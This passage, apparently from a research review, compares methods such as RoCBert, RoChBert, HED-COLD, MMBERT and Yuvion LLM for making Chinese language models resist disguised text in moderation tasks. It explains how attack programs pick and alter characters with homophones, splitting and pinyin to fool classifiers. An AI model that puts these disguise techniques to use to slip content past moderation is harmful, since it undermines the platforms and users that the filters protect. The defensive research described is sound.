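where the sum covers every word v in the sentence. Take the constructed sentence 我们明天上午在公园门口见面然后一起去吃饭 ("We're meeting at the park gate tomorrow morning and then going to eat together"), which has 20 characters and 11 words. Suppose that deleting 公园 ("park") raises the loss by 3 and deleting any other word raises it by 1. The two characters of 公园 then have a 21% chance each, compared with 3% for each character in the other two-character words. Unlike Argot's ranking, this one doesn't depend on a target model.

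Finally, the program picks a change at random from nine kinds, including homophones, look-alikes, splitting, full pinyin and synonyms. It can then apply another change to the result. The probability of k changes to the same character is

q(1 − q)^(k−1), with q = 0.7,

so 70% of the chosen characters receive one change, 21% receive two and 9% receive more. If the program picks three characters, the chance that at least one receives several changes is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

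One possible result is 我们名天上午在g0ng园门口见面然后一起去口乞饭. The program replaced 明 with its homophone 名 and split 吃 ("eat") into 口乞. It also changed 公 to "gong", then replaced the "o" with a zero.

The nine kinds exclude pinyin abbreviation but include deleting a character, which reverses the meaning if that character is 不 ("not"). Pairing the original sentence with the changed one then teaches the model to treat opposites as equivalent, though only a small share of deletions can have this effect.

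### Learning that two sentences match

RoCBert's main training task is to recognize which sentences belong together. The model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and training brings the lists for a sentence s and its altered version s′ closer together while pushing other sentences away. In slightly simplified form, the loss to be minimized is

−log [ e^(sim(s, s′)/τ) / ( e^(sim(s, s′)/τ) + Σ e^(sim(s, t)/τ) ) ].

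Here, sim is the similarity of two lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, and the sum covers the other sentences t in the same training batch. The constant τ is 0.01, which greatly magnifies small differences. Suppose there is only one other sentence, and its similarity to s is 0.85. The loss is about 0.007 if the altered version's similarity to s is 0.90, but about 5 if it is 0.80, in which case the model has to change a good deal.

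The model also learns to fill gaps in text, as BERT does. Su and colleagues published it with a test sentence meaning "Paris is the capital of France". In the sentence, "ba" replaces the first character of 巴黎 ("Paris") and 系 replaces 是 ("is"). The model has to supply the missing first character of the Chinese word for "France".

To see which parts of the method mattered, Su and colleagues trained smaller versions on a million texts and tested them on news titles.

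| Version | Accuracy, unaltered titles | Accuracy under Argot |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| No sentence matching | 54.6% | 33.8% |
| No gap filling | 55.0% | 39.3% |
| Subword tokens for Latin text | 55.4% | 35.7% |
| No shape | 53.4% | 41.9% |
| No sound | 54.7% | 42.1% |

Removing sentence matching hurt performance the most, far more than removing sound or shape information. This helps explain ChineseBERT's uneven results, since the model had sound and shape information but no altered sentences to learn from. Training with random noise inside the model, instead of altered text, also rarely helped.

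The choice of tokens mattered almost as much. The full method gives every Latin letter its own token, so "keb1" still shares three tokens with "kebi". A subword tokenizer learns its pieces from clean text, so one changed letter can split a word into different pieces.

### Where sound and shape enter

RoCBert represents a pronunciation by adding up the embeddings of its letters, regardless of their order. Su and colleagues argue that the letters alone usually identify a syllable. This fails for more than a dozen pairs, such as guo and gou or duo and dou, so 国 (guó, "country") and 狗 (gǒu, "dog") have the same pronunciation representation, apart from any tone information.

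For shape, an image network processes a 32-by-32-pixel picture. Before the main training, Su and colleagues trained this network to give similar results for a character and its visually altered forms. For a split character, they added the results for the two parts, so that the sum for 日 and 月 should be close to the result for 明. Skipping this early training lowered accuracy under Argot to 40.1%, below the 41.9% of a model with no shape input.

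ChineseBERT mixes the three embeddings before its first layer, so a character with a given pronunciation contributes the same mixture in every sentence. RoCBert adds sound and shape at one early layer, after the model has begun to take in the context. If h is the model's current representation of a character, p its sound and v its shape, the new representation is a weighted average:

h′ = (w₁h + w₂p + w₃v) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃).

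The weights depend on h, so the model can rely more on sound where the character doesn't fit its surroundings. Accuracy under Argot was only slightly higher with this method (44.6%) than when Su and colleagues joined the embeddings as in ChineseBERT (43.8%).

### RoCBert's results in 2022

The next table gives accuracy on ChnSentiCorp, a collection of reviews. The attacks could change at most 20% of the text, and each model had learned the task from 2,000 reviews.

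| Attack | BERT | ChineseBERT | RoCBert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.16% | 91.01% | 91.45% |
| RoCBert's own program | 58.57% | 60.07% | 81.62% |
| TextFooler | 62.29% | 65.73% | 83.11% |
| Argot | 46.65% | 47.78% | 68.40% |

Larger models were not always more robust. The large version of MacBERT, another Chinese model, scored 41.83% under Argot, below the smaller version's 44.34%.

RoCBert's lead of more than 20 points over ChineseBERT was unusually large. Under Argot, the lead was 8 to 10 points on three other tasks and only 2 points on news titles. The small number of training reviews may have contributed, because the other models had little else to learn the task from. RoCBert had the highest accuracy on unaltered text in four of the five tasks. It scored 81.3% on the fifth, which was deciding whether one sentence follows from another, about a point below the best model.

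Su and colleagues also tried two defences that work with existing models. Placing a spelling checker in front of the model helped only slightly and sometimes lowered accuracy. Adversarial training, which adds altered texts to the training data, helped much more, but those texts came from the same attack program as the test. RoCBert did about as well without this advantage, and better still when combined with adversarial training.

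### A smaller gain on real messages

Su and colleagues found 2,000 toxic messages in a sample of 50,000 from a conversation platform. They added 2,000 random harmless messages, kept a tenth of the total for testing and trained every model on most of the rest.

| Model | Accuracy | Toxic messages detected | Flagged messages that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChineseBERT | 85.5% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
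| Ernie-gram | 85.9% | 81.4% | 87.4% |
| RoCBert | 87.1% | 83.1% | 89.3% |

RoCBert's advantage over Ernie-gram, the next-best model, is about five of the 400 test messages. Su and colleagues attribute the small gap to fine-tuning, during which all the models learned from real disguises. In the earlier tests, only RoCBert had trained on altered text. Fine-tuning on a few thousand labelled messages from the platform may therefore provide much of the benefit of RoCBert's expensive training.

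The figures also imply that RoCBert flagged about 10% of the harmless messages and Ernie-gram about 12%. Toxic messages made up 4% of the original sample. At that rate, 10,000 messages would include 400 toxic ones. RoCBert would catch about 333 of them and wrongly flag about 960 harmless ones, so roughly three out of four flags would be false alarms. A platform could reduce false alarms by requiring higher confidence before flagging a message, but it would then miss more toxic ones.

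### Adding the knowledge during fine-tuning

Training RoCBert took 64 graphics processors and two terabytes of text. The similarly named RoChBert is instead added to an existing model during fine-tuning. Its team includes Argot's lead author.

Zhang and colleagues built a graph of 7,707 characters, with links between those that sound or look alike. They compared stroke order as well as pictures of the characters, which shows that 微 and 薇 share most of their strokes despite their different layouts. A standard algorithm then gives each character an embedding based on its neighbours in the graph. RoChBert combines these embeddings with the output of the existing model's last layer, whereas RoCBert adds its features near the start.

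RoChBert also makes adversarial training more efficient. An attack program changes a text step by step, and the model's confidence in the right label might fall from 97% to 85%, then 62%, before the third change makes it choose the wrong label. Ordinary adversarial training keeps only the final text, but RoChBert also keeps the intermediate ones, so it needs fewer successful attacks to produce the same amount of data. On ChnSentiCorp, it used 17% to 25% of the training reviews to generate this data, while ordinary adversarial training used all of them.

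The table shows how often three attacks fooled BERT on these reviews when each could change up to 20% of the characters. PWWS and TextBugger both look for important words but rank them differently.

| Defence | PWWS | TextBugger | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 69.3% | 8.2% |
| Spelling corrector | 64.9% | 71.3% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 50.3% | 64.1% | 16.2% |
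| RoChBert | 31.6% | 34.9% | 11.0% |

RoChBert roughly halved the success rates of the two targeted attacks. Both kinds of training made the model somewhat more vulnerable to changes in random words.

The method does not reduce accuracy on unaltered reviews and news, but it does when the task is deciding how two sentences are related. On that task, BERT's accuracy on unaltered text fell from 71.6% to between 67.3% and 70.3%, depending on the attack used for training, although Zhang and colleagues write that the method does not reduce accuracy on such text. The sentences are short, averaging 24 and 11 characters, so a few changes may alter their meaning as well as their appearance.

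The more elaborate way of combining the embeddings was not always better either. On film reviews, TextBugger succeeded 19.4% of the time against a version that simply joined them and 29.2% of the time against the full system. The full system was better only when the attack could change any number of characters (36.4%, against 73.2% for the simpler version), and people may not be able to read texts changed that much.

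RoChBert doesn't cover split characters. Zhang and colleagues expect simple rules to filter them out, but such rules could also merge characters that should stay separate, as in the sentence about women's basketball.

### Training large language models on homophones

In *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025) apply adversarial training to large language models. They replaced words in 10,000 posts from COLDataset with alternatives suggested by typing software, which should be more plausible substitutes than random homophones. They also reordered parts of sentences. The resulting dataset, HED-COLD, has 7,000 posts for training and 3,000 for testing.

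They then discarded any altered post whose embedding had a similarity below 0.6 to the original's. In a manual check, about 96% of the remaining pairs had the same meaning and tone. Like the similarity check in *Expanding Scope*, the filter may have removed some altered posts that were still readable.

A language model first judges an original post and explains its meaning, then learns to give the same judgement and explanation for the altered version. This is fine-tuning on labelled examples, though Wu and colleagues call it pretraining. They compared the results with models trained only on the 25,726 ordinary posts. Each cell shows accuracy without, then with, the new training.

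| Model | Ordinary posts | Posts with homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 56.3% → 82.1% | 52.4% → 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.5% → 82.7% | 72.3% → 85.8% |
| BERT | 81.5% → 82.2% | 80.7% → 82.8% |
| Chinese RoBERTa | 82.4% → 83.8% | 81.4% → 83.7% |

Most of the improvement in the Qwen models did not come from training on homophones. Qwen2.5-7B gained 13.5 points on altered posts, but also 9.2 on ordinary ones. When Wu and colleagues left the homophones out of the new training data, the model still reached 80.2% on altered posts, keeping more than half of the gain. The two BERT-type models had little to recover because homophones had lowered their scores by only about a point.

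False alarm rates are hard to work out from the published scores. For the Qwen models, the accuracy, precision and recall imply that the class being scored makes up about 40% of the test posts before the new training and 60% after it, probably because the scores switch from offensive posts to harmless ones. If so, Qwen2.5-7B wrongly flagged about 24% of harmless altered posts before the training and 16% after it, while its detection rate rose from 66% to 88%. These figures are uncertain because neither class size matches the nearly even split that Wu and colleagues describe.

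A test on Xiao and colleagues' posts gives clearer evidence, because a different program had made those homophones. Here, the training improved the reading of homophones in particular. Qwen2.5-7B's macro F1 rose from 0.624 to 0.725 on the altered posts but only from 0.693 to 0.701 on the originals. Mistral, a European model, rose from 0.547 to 0.718 on the altered posts.

HED-COLD also contains nearly as many harmless posts as offensive ones, all altered in the same way, so a model cannot do well on it by treating odd spelling as a sign of abuse. This may be why the training avoided the overcorrection that Yang and colleagues saw after fine-tuning on a few dozen examples.

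### Reading the text aloud

A model can also receive sound as audio. *MMBERT* (Xue, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses software to read each post aloud, then passes the recording to a speech encoder. An image encoder receives pictures of the words. Separate components handle text, speech and images, and a small network sets the weight of each. Training aligns the speech and image features of altered posts with the text features of the originals.

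On Xiao and colleagues' posts, MMBERT was 94.3% accurate, compared with 86.3% for ChineseBERT and 80.6% for BERT. Speech contributed more than images, as text and speech together reached 91.2%, while text and images reached 87.7%. The network gave speech more weight for homophones and images more weight for posts with emoji.

These scores are weak evidence of how well the models would handle new disguises, because Xue and colleagues trained and tested every model on parts of the same collection, where one program had made all the homophones. MMBERT is also slower than BERT, taking 6.3 milliseconds to process a text instead of 3.5, apparently not counting the time to generate the speech.

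### Training throughout the model's development

By 2026, developers were building resistance to disguise into large models at several stages. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), from Alibaba's security laboratory, describes a model trained for content moderation. It first reads large amounts of text about moderation rules and known forms of evasion. Next, it learns from labelled examples, including disguised ones. It then produces several answers to each case, and a reward function scores them. If r is the reward for one answer, training encourages or discourages that answer according to

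(r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If four answers earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the two good ones get +1 and the two bad ones get −1. The reward depends on the final decision, the reasoning and how well that reasoning fits the moderation rules, so a model that flags a post for the wrong reason can get a lower reward. Fine-tuning on labels alone can raise detection without improving understanding, and this reward addresses that weakness.

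The laboratory's main evasion test began with real disguised texts, including homophones and split characters, which a program rewrote to get past the model. The score combines the share of texts that got through with how much of their meaning survived, and texts that people could no longer read count as failures for the attacker. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 79.4 out of 100, the best of the models tested. If the rewritten texts kept 80% of their meaning on average, about 26% would have got through.

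The same laboratory created the training data and the test, so the test probably favours its model. The score also mixes changes of spelling with euphemisms and other rewording. The model lost a little general ability. It scored 82.2% on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and 82.8% on MMLU, a similar set in English. Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, scored 85.8% and 84.8%.

### Does training help with unfamiliar changes?

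The main objection to this training is that it may protect a model only against changes seen in training. Zhang and colleagues tested RoChBert on what they call unknown attacks. They trained BERT with texts from TextBugger and attacked it with PWWS, which succeeded on 28.1% of reviews. The rate was 31.6% when they had trained with PWWS and 67.7% without a defence. The protection evidently doesn't depend on how an attacker chooses words. But both programs drew their substitutes from the same sets of similar characters, so BERT had already been trained on the same kinds of changes.

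RoCBert's tests have a similar limit. The model's training included all five of Argot's types of change, as well as the synonym substitution that TextFooler uses. Su and colleagues describe both attacks as unknown to the model, but this is true only of the programs themselves.

Training carries over less well between different types of change. In the earlier experiments with ISSC, retraining BERT on ISSC's texts also helped against Argot, which, like ISSC, uses sound and shape. Retraining on texts from BERT-Attack, which relies on context, barely helped against either program. The source of the changes matters even within one type. In the READIN experiments, training on random homophones failed to prepare a model for people's typing errors.

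A stricter test would leave one type of change out of training. For example, researchers could train a model on homophones and pinyin, then test it on the split characters that Wang and colleagues used in SinoGlyphBench. The test would also need harmless posts with the same changes, to show whether the model reads the new forms or merely flags them. Gemini 3.1 Pro already handled the split characters almost perfectly, so a specially trained model would have to do very well to justify the extra training.
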